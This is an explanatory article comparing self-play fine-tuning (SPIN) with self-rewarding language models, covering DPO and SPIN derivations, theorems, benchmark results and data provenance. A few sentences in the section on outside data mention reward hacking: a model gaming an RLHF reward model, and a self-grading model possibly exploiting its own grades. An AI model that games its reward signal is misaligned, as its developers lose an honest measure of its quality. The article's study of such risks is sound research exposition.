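# Self-play fine-tuning on human demonstrations compared with training on a model's own judgments

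## What the two kinds of training loop share and where they differ

In self-improvement training, a language model learns from text that it generated itself. Developers usually train a language model first to predict the next word across a large body of text, and then to answer requests well. The second stage has traditionally relied on people to write example answers or say which of two answers they prefer, which is slow and expensive. In January 2024, two research groups proposed getting more out of this human work by training the model in repeated rounds. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, in which each new version of a model learns to prefer fixed reference answers to the previous version's answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had the model grade its own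 answers and trained it on the grades.

SPIN's reference answers are demonstrations, which are answers written by a person or a stronger model for the trained model to imitate. Demonstrations are one form of anchor, meaning data or a signal that the model in training did not produce and cannot change. Methods like SPIN are anchored self-play, while methods in which the model itself judges which answer is better are self-judged loops. The two kinds of loop share much of their training procedure.

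### Probabilities, demonstrations and distance

Given a prompt $x$, a language model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. An answer is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Multiplying hundreds of fractions gives a tiny number, so researchers work with logarithms. The model samples an answer by drawing tokens one at a time according to their conditional probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a different answer each time.

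Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of demonstrations. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q,\; y\sim p_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $q$ is the source of the prompts and $p_{\text{data}}$ the distribution from which the demonstrations come. A demonstration that already has probability one adds nothing to the loss, and an improbable one adds a great deal. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that the resulting update applies the same constant coefficient to every token of a demonstration. SFT has no place for a bad answer. It pushes the demonstrations up, and other answers lose probability only because the total must come to one.

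KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on the order in which they are compared. For example, if a prompt has only two possible answers, and $p$ gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% while $q$ gives each 50%, then $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is about 0.37 and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is about 0.51. Minimising the SFT loss also minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$, because the two differ only by a constant that training cannot affect. A model that reached the minimum would give each answer with the same probability as the source of the demonstrations. Both loops also use KL divergence as a penalty that keeps the model near an earlier version of itself.

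### Learning from pairs

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observe. A preference pair records such a verdict: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The older way to use pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins by fitting a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model to maximise

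$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the model produced by SFT, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues explain that a reward model is accurate only for the kind of answers on which it was fitted, and that without the penalty the language model could drift toward answers whose scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

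Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises the penalised objective is the reference model with the probability of each answer multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled by a factor $Z(x)$ so that the total is one:

$$p_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

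Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p_r(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another answer to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model yields the DPO loss,

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

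where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

The implicit reward, $\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$, measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer compared with the reference model. It does not measure how probable the answer is, and it is at best an indirect sign of how good the answer is. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every answer has an implicit reward of zero, whatever its quality. If an answer's probability then doubles, its implicit reward becomes $\beta\log 2$. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the full reward also includes an offset for each prompt, so only differences between answers to the same prompt are meaningful.

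Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. At that value, if the preferred answer has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved, their implicit rewards differ by 0.14, which the loss converts to a 53% chance that the first beats the second. A 90% chance would require the ratio between the two probabilities to shift by a factor of about 3.5 billion. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the factor builds up over every token of both answers. The loss constrains only the gap between the rewards, so the preferred answer may itself become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster.

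A pair has the most influence on training when its preferred answer has the lower implicit reward, and its influence shrinks as the preferred answer's reward rises above the other's. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

### One round of the loop

The original form of DPO trains a model once on a fixed set of preference pairs. Iterative DPO repeats this training over several rounds, with new pairs each time.

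1. Sample answers to a set of prompts from the current model.
2. Form pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.
3. Train on the pairs with DPO or a closely related loss, starting from the current model.
4. Put the new model in place of the old one and return to the first step.

SPIN and self-rewarding training both fit this description. With the usual choice of loss function, SPIN's objective has the same form as DPO's. According to *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), the reference model is typically the model from which training starts, and in a loop that starting point changes each round. In SPIN, for example, each version of the model is the reference for training the next. The penalty therefore limits how far the model moves within a round, but not how far it moves over many rounds. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a later self-play method, instead measures the penalty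 from the initial model in every round.

The two families differ in the second step. Yuan and colleagues credit iterative DPO to 2023 work by Xu and colleagues, which used a fixed external reward model to choose the preferred answers, but iterative DPO doesn't require that source. In anchored self-play, the demonstration is always the preferred answer, and the previous version of the model, known as the opponent, supplies the rejected one. The method assumes the demonstration is better, so no grading is needed. In a self-judged loop, the model writes both answers and judges which is better.

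That assessment usually comes from LLM-as-a-judge prompting, in which a language model receives a question, an answer and written instructions for scoring the answer. The instructions of Yuan and colleagues award up to five points, one at a time, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and they require a brief justification before the score. The model samples several answers to a prompt; the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring become a pair, and a tie produces no pair. The wording of the instructions matters a good deal. Before any self-rewarding round, the same fine-tuned model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs under these instructions and on only 26.6% under another five-point scheme that described the scores as quality grades. (Tied scores probably account for a figure below one half.)

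In anchored self-play, the preferred answers are human demonstrations that stay the same from round to round, while in a self-judged loop they change with the model. A demonstration may be something the model would almost never have written, whereas a self-judged loop can only promote answers that the model already produces. Anchored self-play also needs a demonstration for every prompt, so it cannot use any prompt the way a self-judged loop can. The self-judged loop still relies on some human work. Yuan and colleagues prepare the model with human-derived examples, called seed data, before the first round of self-grading.

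### The same prompt in both loops

Chen and colleagues give an example that shows the difference. The prompt asks for the most popular form of transport among commuters in Southampton. The demonstration includes a disclaimer about not having current data, names buses, and adds that the city has good trains and taxis. Before SPIN training, the model answered that 55% of commuters drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures they suspect the model made up. After one round, the model's answer also included a disclaimer about current data, named the public transport network, and mentioned cycling, walking and private cars.

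The two model answers come from successive versions of the model. If a self-judged loop had instead sampled both from one version, the pairs would look like this.

| Loop | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored self-play, first round | Demonstration | Answer with percentages |
| Anchored self-play, second round | Demonstration | Cautious, longer answer |
| Self-judged loop, if the judge scores caution higher | Cautious, longer answer | Answer with percentages |
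| Self-judged loop, if the judge scores precise figures higher | Answer with percentages | Cautious, longer answer |

In the second row, anchored self-play treats the cautious answer as the loser because it came from the model, even though that answer is arguably as good as the demonstration and certainly fuller. The last row shows the corresponding worry about self-judgment, which is that a model that favors confident statistics would reinforce that preference, with no demonstration to counter it. A demonstration can also be wrong. The example doesn't establish how most Southampton commuters travel. They may well drive, in which case the invented percentages point to the right answer and the demonstration to the wrong one. Chen and colleagues call the demonstrations in this experiment human-annotated, but they drew them from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that its makers produced with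 OpenAI's models.

### Why board games do not settle the matter

Chen and colleagues liken SPIN to AlphaGo Zero, whose success may suggest that human data is unnecessary. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started the program from random play and trained it on games against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. They also trained a second network of the same design on the moves of human experts. That network predicted expert moves better, but the self-taught program played better than it within a day. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the approach to chess and shogi with no domain knowledge except the rules.

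But that exception is a large one. When a game ends, the rules score the final position as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in chess, 0 for a draw. The program supplied its own moves and opponent, but the rules determined the result, and training could not change how they did so. The rules of Go are therefore an anchor in the full sense, and an unusually good one, because they can score any number of games and always identify the winner correctly.

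Open-ended text has no rule like the one that decides who wins a game of Go. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy illustrated this in 2024 by asking what an objective reward for summarising an article would be. According to The Decoder, he also imagined training AlphaGo with RLHF, where people would compare board positions and pick the ones they liked, and a reward model would learn to mimic their impressions. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. Kwan and colleagues observe that earlier data-free self-play for language models depended on such checks, which cannot be used for writing or research questions because these admit many valid answers. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) points out that prompts differ too, since a game simulator can place a player in any position, while language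 models mostly learn from questions that people thought to ask.

Each loop keeps only part of what made AlphaGo Zero work. AlphaGo Zero was trained to win under the fixed rules of Go, so it could become better than any teacher. Self-play fine-tuning on human demonstrations also uses a standard from outside the model, but it trains the model to match the demonstrations, which leaves nothing to gain once the match is perfect. Training on a model's own judgments has no such limit, but the standard shifts during training because the model being trained is also the judge.

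### Two claims about outside data

These differences lead people to make two claims, often together. The first is that outside data prevents drift, where drift means change over rounds that raises the loop's own training signal while quality by an outside measure stalls or falls. Karpathy described this danger for ordinary RLHF, where a model trained for too long learns to game the reward model. The same fear is natural when the model is its own judge, and demonstrations look like the remedy because the model cannot rewrite them. The second claim is that the quality of the outside data sets a ceiling, meaning the highest quality, by an outside measure, that a loop can reach from its given data and judge. Silver and colleagues raised this possibility for expert data in Go, and Kwan and colleagues assert it of human supervision for language models.

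If both claims were true, a developer would have to trade off protection from drift against room to improve. But one claim could be true and the other false. A loop with demonstrations might still become unstable, and a model trained on demonstrations might do better on an outside test than the demonstrations would.

The two founding papers already disagree along these lines, and each comments on the other. Yuan and colleagues write that SPIN hits a bottleneck once the model's answers reach human performance, and they object that it needs a human answer for every prompt. Chen and colleagues see an advantage in SPIN needing no intermediate reward or preference feedback. They concede that a fixed target puts a ceiling on performance, and propose a target that changes over time as future work. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether a model that grades itself can learn to exploit its own grades.

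## Self-play fine-tuning with demonstrations as the target

After SFT, a language model usually still writes worse answers than the demonstrations it learned from, and repeating the training does little to close the gap. Chen and colleagues saw this in zephyr-7b-sft-full, a seven-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a selection of 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat. One more pass through the same data (an epoch) lowered the model's average score on six standard tests from 58.14 to 57.23. They developed SPIN to try to improve a model further with the same demonstrations when more SFT apparently no longer helps. SPIN keeps the demonstrations as the target and adds the model's own answers as examples of what it should write less often.

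### A game between two versions of one model

Chen and colleagues describe each round as a two-player game. The opponent is the current model, with parameters $\theta_t$, which answers every prompt in the demonstration set. The main player is a function $f(x,y)$ that scores each answer, and training adjusts $f$ so that demonstrations score higher than the opponent's answers. The opponent is then updated toward answers that $f$ scores highly, which makes its next answers harder to distinguish from demonstrations. Generative adversarial networks are similar, but they use one network to produce samples and a separate one to distinguish them from real data. In SPIN, both players are the same language model at successive stages of training.

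In the simplest version of the game, the main player maximises the average gap between the two scores:

$$f_{t+1}=\arg\max_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big],\qquad x\sim q,\; y\sim p_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid x),\; y'\sim p_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x).$$

For the Southampton question, $y$ is the demonstration that opens with a disclaimer and names buses, and $y'$ is the answer that gives percentages. A well-trained $f$ scores $y$ higher. The score reflects how much an answer resembles the demonstrations rather than the opponent's answers, and the formula has no term for accuracy or usefulness. Any regular difference between the two sources, including length or tone, can therefore affect the score.

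Maximising the gap in this form has no natural end. The score of an opponent's answer can fall toward minus infinity, and each further drop counts as much as the last. Chen and colleagues therefore minimise $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x,y)-f(x,y'))]$ for a loss $\ell$ that decreases as the gap grows. The linear loss $\ell(t)=-t$ would give back the original problem, so they chose the logistic loss,

$$\ell(t)=\log\big(1+e^{-t}\big),$$

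which is smooth, never negative, and almost flat once the gap is large. Under the linear loss, widening the gap by two always lowers the loss by two. Under the logistic loss, widening it from zero to two lowers the loss by about 0.57, and widening it from five to seven lowers it by less than 0.006. Training thus has little reason to keep separating a pair that it has already separated well. The logistic loss discourages extreme scores without ruling them out, and later researchers proposed further repairs.

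Once $f_{t+1}$ is fixed, the opponent's turn is to find a model whose answers get high scores without moving too far from the current one:

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q,\;y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[f_{t+1}(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

This is the penalised objective behind RLHF and DPO, with $f_{t+1}$ in place of the reward, the opponent in place of the reference model and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Its solution has the same form too:

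$$\widehat p(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(f_{t+1}(x,y)/\lambda\big).$$

At this point each round would still involve two jobs, training a scoring function and then tuning a language model against it. There is also a technical obstacle, because for an arbitrary $f$ there may be no setting of the model's parameters that produces $\widehat p$. Chen and colleagues deal with both problems by restricting the main player to scores of the form

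$$f(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)},$$

with one such score for each possible setting $\theta$ of the parameters. When one puts a score of this form into the solution, $\lambda$ cancels, the old model's probability cancels, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is all that remains. The best new opponent is then the very model that defines the best score, so a single search finds both. Its loss is

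$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta,\theta_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The resulting algorithm is short.

1. Take a model that has been through SFT, and a set of prompts with one demonstration each.
2. Sample one answer to every prompt from the current model.
3. Find new parameters that minimise the SPIN loss over all the pairs, holding the current model fixed in the denominators.
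4. Make the new model the opponent and return to step 2, for a chosen number of rounds.

Every pair starts a round with a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, because the implicit rewards are all zero. For the Southampton pair, training can lower the loss by making the disclaimer answer more probable, the percentages less probable, or both. The next round uses an answer from the updated model, and this answer already resembles the demonstration more closely. Chen and colleagues compare this progression to curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before hard ones.

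### The same formula as DPO, with a different kind of pair

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) implemented SPIN as repeated DPO, with the demonstration as the preferred answer, in *NeMo-Aligner*, a toolkit they built at NVIDIA. The documentation of verl, another training library, also treats the SPIN and DPO losses as equivalent within a round when SPIN uses the logistic loss.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless call the methods fundamentally different. DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences and fits a fixed set of preference data, which it can do in one pass. SPIN is based on telling two sources apart, a task that changes whenever the opponent does, so the method is iterative. SPIN also permits other convex, decreasing losses, such as the hinge loss, and with these it no longer resembles DPO.

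In choosing between SPIN and DPO, where the pairs come from probably matters more than how the methods are derived. If the opponent writes a better answer than the demonstration, a competent judge would mark it as the preferred answer in a DPO pair, but SPIN would train the model away from it. However, SPIN needs no data beyond the SFT set, and developers can run it between SFT and preference training.

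### What Theorem 5.2 guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove a two-part result, Theorem 5.2, about where this process can stop. The theorem assumes that the loss $\ell$ is convex, never increases and has a negative slope at zero. The logistic loss meets all three conditions. The theorem also assumes that some setting of the parameters makes the model match the data distribution exactly, so that $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)=p_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid x)$.

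- If the current model already matches the demonstrations, so that $p_{\theta_t}=p_{\text{data}}$, then $\theta_t$ is a global minimum of the SPIN loss for every $\lambda\ge 0$.
- If it does not match them, there is some $\lambda$ for which $\theta_t$ is not a global minimum.

The first part follows from symmetry. When both answers in a pair come from the same distribution, the pair is equally likely to occur in either order. Suppose training opens a gap of one in favour of answer A over answer B. The loss drops to 0.31 when A is the demonstration and rises to 1.31 when B is, for an average of 0.81, which is worse than the 0.69 with no gap. Because the loss is convex, any other gap also raises the average, so training cannot lower it by favouring either answer.

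For the second part, Chen and colleagues try $p_{\text{data}}$ itself as the next model and ask how its loss changes as $\lambda$ rises from zero. The loss starts at $\ell(0)$, the same value that the current model has, and its initial slope is

$$\ell'(0)\,\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\theta_t}\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_t}\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}\big)\Big].$$

Both divergences are positive when the distributions differ, and $\ell'(0)$ is negative, so for a small enough $\lambda$, matching the demonstrations gives a lower loss than leaving the model unchanged.

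The theorem shows that SPIN has a fixed point where the model matches the demonstrations, but not that training will reach it or how many rounds that would take. Its second part guarantees room for improvement only at some $\lambda$. How small $\lambda$ must be depends on the current model, but a developer has to pick a value in advance. A companion theorem gives the exact update for the logistic loss at any $\lambda$, under a stronger assumption about what the model can represent. The theorem also does not apply if the network cannot exactly reproduce the distribution the demonstrations came from, which may be the case for real networks.

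Finite data are a further problem, because the symmetry argument relies on averages over the whole distribution, where the same answer can win in one pair and lose in another. A training set has one demonstration for each prompt, and that demonstration always wins. A large network could therefore keep lowering the loss by memorising the demonstrations, even if its own answers were already as good.

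The theorem also doesn't explain why SPIN should improve on SFT. The SFT loss is also lowest when the model matches the demonstrations, so in theory both methods have the same optimum. If SPIN does better in practice, the reason must lie in how it learns from a limited set of examples, most likely in its use of rejected answers, which show what the model actually tends to write. The theorem treats the demonstrations as the target regardless of their quality, though the authors acknowledge that a fixed target limits how good the model can become.

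### The original experiment

Chen and colleagues ran SPIN on zephyr-7b-sft-full, which derives from the 2023 model Mistral-7B. They randomly sampled 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k, which Hugging Face had also used for SFT, and kept only the first exchange of each dialogue. They then ran four iterations, numbered 0 to 3, of two epochs each.

From iteration 1 on, the training set included the previous round's pairs along with the new ones, which doubled its size to 100,000 pairs. This departs slightly from the algorithm in the theorem. Some of the rejected answers come from an older model, so training would still push the current model to change even if it matched the demonstrations perfectly.

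The evaluation used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face ran using six tests. ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande test commonsense reasoning, MMLU covers many subjects, TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Test | Before SPIN | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | DPO, for comparison |
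|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 | 33.43 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 | 55.19 |
| ARC | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 | 63.65 |
| HellaSwag | 82.85 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 | 84.44 |
| Winogrande | 74.19 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 | 72.61 |
| MMLU | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 | 58.52 |
| Average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | 61.31 |

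The average score rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. The gains were uneven, with GSM8K and TruthfulQA accounting for more than three quarters of the total and Winogrande and MMLU ending slightly below where they began. The results are still useful for a model that had apparently learned all it could from the same data.

On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to open-ended questions, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 by iteration 2, above the 6.57 of vicuna-13b-v1.5, a model nearly twice the size. This result is perhaps more informative than the leaderboard scores, because most of the leaderboard's tests are multiple choice and don't assess the model's writing. Results on a few other tests were mixed but mostly positive. For example, accuracy rose from 56.15% to 59.36% on a set of causal-judgment questions but fell from 96.0% to 94.4% on questions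 about sports.

Chen and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached a limit by the last round, but changes to the training could also explain them. For iterations 2 and 3, they cut the peak learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a fifth of its earlier value. In iteration 3 they also raised the penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 5.0. Both changes limit how far the model moves from where it started each round, so smaller gains would be expected even if it had plenty left to learn. Chen and colleagues report no direct measure of how closely the model's answers matched the demonstrations.

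The scores also depend on who ran the tests. In the notes to the SPIN code, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) warn that different versions of the evaluation software give different scores, but they expect the trend to stay the same. The group published the model from each round on Hugging Face as UCLA-AGI, with results from the leaderboard itself. The results for the first round are on the page *zephyr-7b-sft-full-spin-iter0*, and those for the last are on *zephyr-7b-sft-full-spin-iter3*. UCLA-AGI also gives results for iteration 1, and the page *zephyr-7b-sft-full-SPIN* has those for iteration 2.

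| Round | Average, paper | Average, leaderboard | GSM8K, paper | GSM8K, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 0 | 60.80 | 62.37 | 35.10 | 36.69 |
| Iteration 1 | 62.12 | 62.86 | 35.78 | 30.86 |
| Iteration 2 | 62.97 | 63.54 | 38.06 | 32.75 |
| Iteration 3 | 63.16 | 63.70 | 38.97 | 34.19 |

The average score rises every round in both the paper and the leaderboard results, though from iteration 0 to iteration 3 it gains 2.36 points in the paper and 1.33 on the leaderboard. In the paper, the score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, also improves every round, but on the leaderboard it falls by almost six points in iteration 1 and never returns to its iteration 0 level. The leaderboard results therefore support the claim that repeated rounds improve the model overall, but cast doubt on the claim that they keep improving its mathematics.

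### Comparison with DPO, and the ablations

The DPO model in the first table started from the same SFT model and trained on about 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4. SPIN's average was roughly the same after one round and higher after two, when it led on four of the six tests. Chen and colleagues point out that SPIN did this without any new data. This counts in SPIN's favour, but the comparison is between several rounds of SPIN and a single DPO run on different prompts, so it cannot show that demonstrations are generally a better source of pairs than judgments.

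SPIN and preference data seem to supply different things, since DPO on the GPT-4 pairs improved a model that SPIN had stopped improving. When Chen and colleagues trained the iteration 3 model further in this way, its TruthfulQA score rose by about five points, to 60.07. They report a new average of 64.05, a gain of 0.89. The six scores they list for this model average 64.74, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong, but the model improved either way.

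In one ablation, they also varied the number of prompts in iteration 0, using 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 and training for a single epoch each time. The benefit of SPIN grew with the size of the set. By contrast, when they trained Mistral-7B on all of UltraChat200k with ordinary SFT, the second and third epochs added no more than 1%.

Another ablation tested whether training longer on the pairs from iteration 0 could replace new rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first two epochs. Later epochs added little but did no harm, and no amount of extra training in iteration 0 matched the result of iteration 1. This supports the idea behind the loop, that once the model has learned to avoid its old answers, it needs to train against its new ones. However, iteration 1 had twice as many pairs as well as a stronger opponent, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

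### Whose answers the model learned to imitate

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues raise the prospect of human-level performance without expert opponents, but ChatGPT, not people, wrote the demonstrations in their experiment. The demonstrations came from UltraChat, and Chen and colleagues note that its dialogues were "produced using OpenAI's Turbo APIs".

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) created the UltraChat conversations by having one copy of ChatGPT play the user and another play the assistant, as they explain in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*. Most of the opening questions also came from ChatGPT. For questions about the world, they had it name 30 broad topics, divide each into 30 to 50 subtopics, write ten questions on every subtopic, and then ten more based on each question. The copy playing the user tended to slip into the assistant's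 role, so they explicitly told it to stay in character. Afterwards, they deleted lines with too many thank-yous to make the users seem more real. People designed the prompts, and some tasks used existing text from the web, but no human users took part in the conversations.

The demonstration in the Southampton example begins by saying that the writer has no access to current data. A person from Southampton would be unlikely to start that way, but ChatGPT often did. The model therefore learned, at least in part, another model's style from this pair.

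A second example in the paper, about economic growth in the English town of Horsham, suggests that a model can learn the manner of a demonstration without its substance. The demonstration gives no comparison between Horsham and its neighbours and refers the reader to official statistics. By iteration 2, the model also began with a disclaimer about recent data, but then cited a 2019 PwC report for a forecast of 2.3% annual growth in Horsham against 2.8% for the region. Chen and colleagues do not check whether the report exists. Even if it does, the model had learned to give precise figures after a disclaimer that was a reason not to give them. The remaining example, a question about whether two addresses in Bonn were the same place, is more encouraging. The original model wrongly said yes, and so did the iteration 0 model, which added some invented history. From iteration 1 on, the answer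 was correct.

Because a stronger model wrote the demonstrations, the experiment shows that a smaller model can keep learning from a stronger model's text after SFT has stopped helping. This is a form of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The experiment does not show that self-play can bring a model up to the level of human writers. The claim that SPIN needs no help from more advanced models is true of the training rounds but not of the data. The data's origin also changes the comparison with DPO, since both methods relied on OpenAI's models, SPIN for answers and DPO for verdicts.

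The UltraChat results might also overstate how well the method works with human data. ChatGPT's answers may be easier for another language model to reproduce than those of many different people, who vary in style and draw on knowledge the model lacks. If so, the assumption that the model can represent the data distribution would be easier to satisfy with ChatGPT's answers than with human ones. This is a conjecture, because Chen and colleagues did not run a matched experiment with answers written by people.

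The method's mathematics requires a fixed source of answers, but that source can be a person or a model. ChatGPT's text therefore served as an anchor just as human writing would have. This makes a stronger model's demonstrations a legitimate test of whether outside data prevents drift, though they are a much poorer guide to how far human demonstrations limit improvement.

The closest thing to a test on human text comes from work on a related method, DITTO. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) aims to adapt a model to one person's writing from fewer than ten examples, including emails, blog posts and news articles. DITTO, like SPIN, always ranks the demonstration above the model's own answer, but it keeps the same reference model throughout and continues to use answers from all earlier versions of the model. Some of its training pairs also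 rank a later version's answer above an earlier one's. With Mistral 7B, DITTO's win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge favoured its output, was 20.2 percentage points higher than SPIN's.

The number of demonstrations changed along with their source, so this result is not good evidence that SPIN fails on human writing. Shaikh and colleagues note that SPIN was designed for thousands of demonstrations, and they found their modifications important for working with a handful. Some of their data were also not purely human, since the 16 participants in one study produced their demonstrations by editing emails that GPT-4 had drafted.

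### The cost of a reference answer for every prompt

SPIN is appealing because it reuses demonstrations a developer already has. The computation it required was modest even in 2024. On a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, each round took about an hour and a half to generate answers and four to nine hours to train, or roughly 36 hours for all four rounds.

Writing the demonstrations takes the most work for anyone starting from scratch. If a person needed ten minutes to write each answer, 50,000 of them would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Shaikh and colleagues consider even a thousand or so examples an unreasonable demand on one person. ChatGPT wrote the answers in UltraChat, which avoided this work and is probably why SPIN's main experiment used no human demonstrations. This works only when a stronger model is available, so it can't help a developer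 whose own model is already the strongest.

The requirement also means the loop can't use prompts that nobody has answered, however many there are. The ablation on data size suggests that this matters, because the model was still benefiting from more demonstrations at 50,000. Training on unanswered prompts requires another way to choose the winning answer.

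## Self-rewarding training, in which the model grades its own answers

A self-judged loop can use prompts that nobody has answered, because the model's own grades determine which answer is preferred. Yuan and colleagues also wanted the grader to keep improving. Developers who use RLHF freeze the reward model after fitting it, so it cannot improve along with the language model. Grading is a task that can be given in a prompt, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at grading, which would produce better preference pairs for the next round. They called this "a kind of virtuous circle", though they expected the gains to level off in practice.

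### Seed training in answering and grading

Yuan and colleagues started with the base version of Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta that had not yet been trained to answer requests. They first fine-tuned it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on two sets of seed data. Both sets came from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote and ranked the answers.

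The first set, used to train the model to answer, contained 3,200 human-written examples. Each was an opening exchange in English whose answer people had ranked highest.

The second set trained the model to grade answers. Open Assistant has human rankings of several answers to the same prompt, but no scores out of five or written justifications. Yuan and colleagues generated these with an "SFT baseline", a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained on the first set alone. They kept an evaluation only if its scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. Many of the scores were 4, so they discarded some of those evaluations to make the set less lopsided, which left 1,630 training examples.

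### From new prompts to a new model

After the seed training, each round had five steps.

1. Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's own chat version of the same base model, writes new prompts. It sees eight examples, six from the seed data and two that a model wrote, and produces more of the same kind. Filters remove near-duplicates and unsuitable prompts.
2. The model in training samples four answers to each prompt.
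3. The same model grades each answer three times under the additive five-point instructions, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

The repeated grading in step 3 matters because the model samples its grades just as it samples its answers, so the same answer can get a 4 on one attempt and a 3 on the next. Suppose four answers to the Southampton question receive grades of 4, 4, 4; 4, 4, 3; 5, 4, 4; and 4, 4, 4. Their averages are 4, 3.67, 4.33 and 4, so the third answer is preferred to the second. Averaging has broken what might have been a four-way tie, but the result depends on two of the twelve grades. DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so it would treat a 5 against a 1 in the same way.

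| Model | Starts from | Trained on | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Llama 2 70B | Nothing further | None |
| M1 | M0 | 3,200 answering and 1,630 grading examples | SFT |
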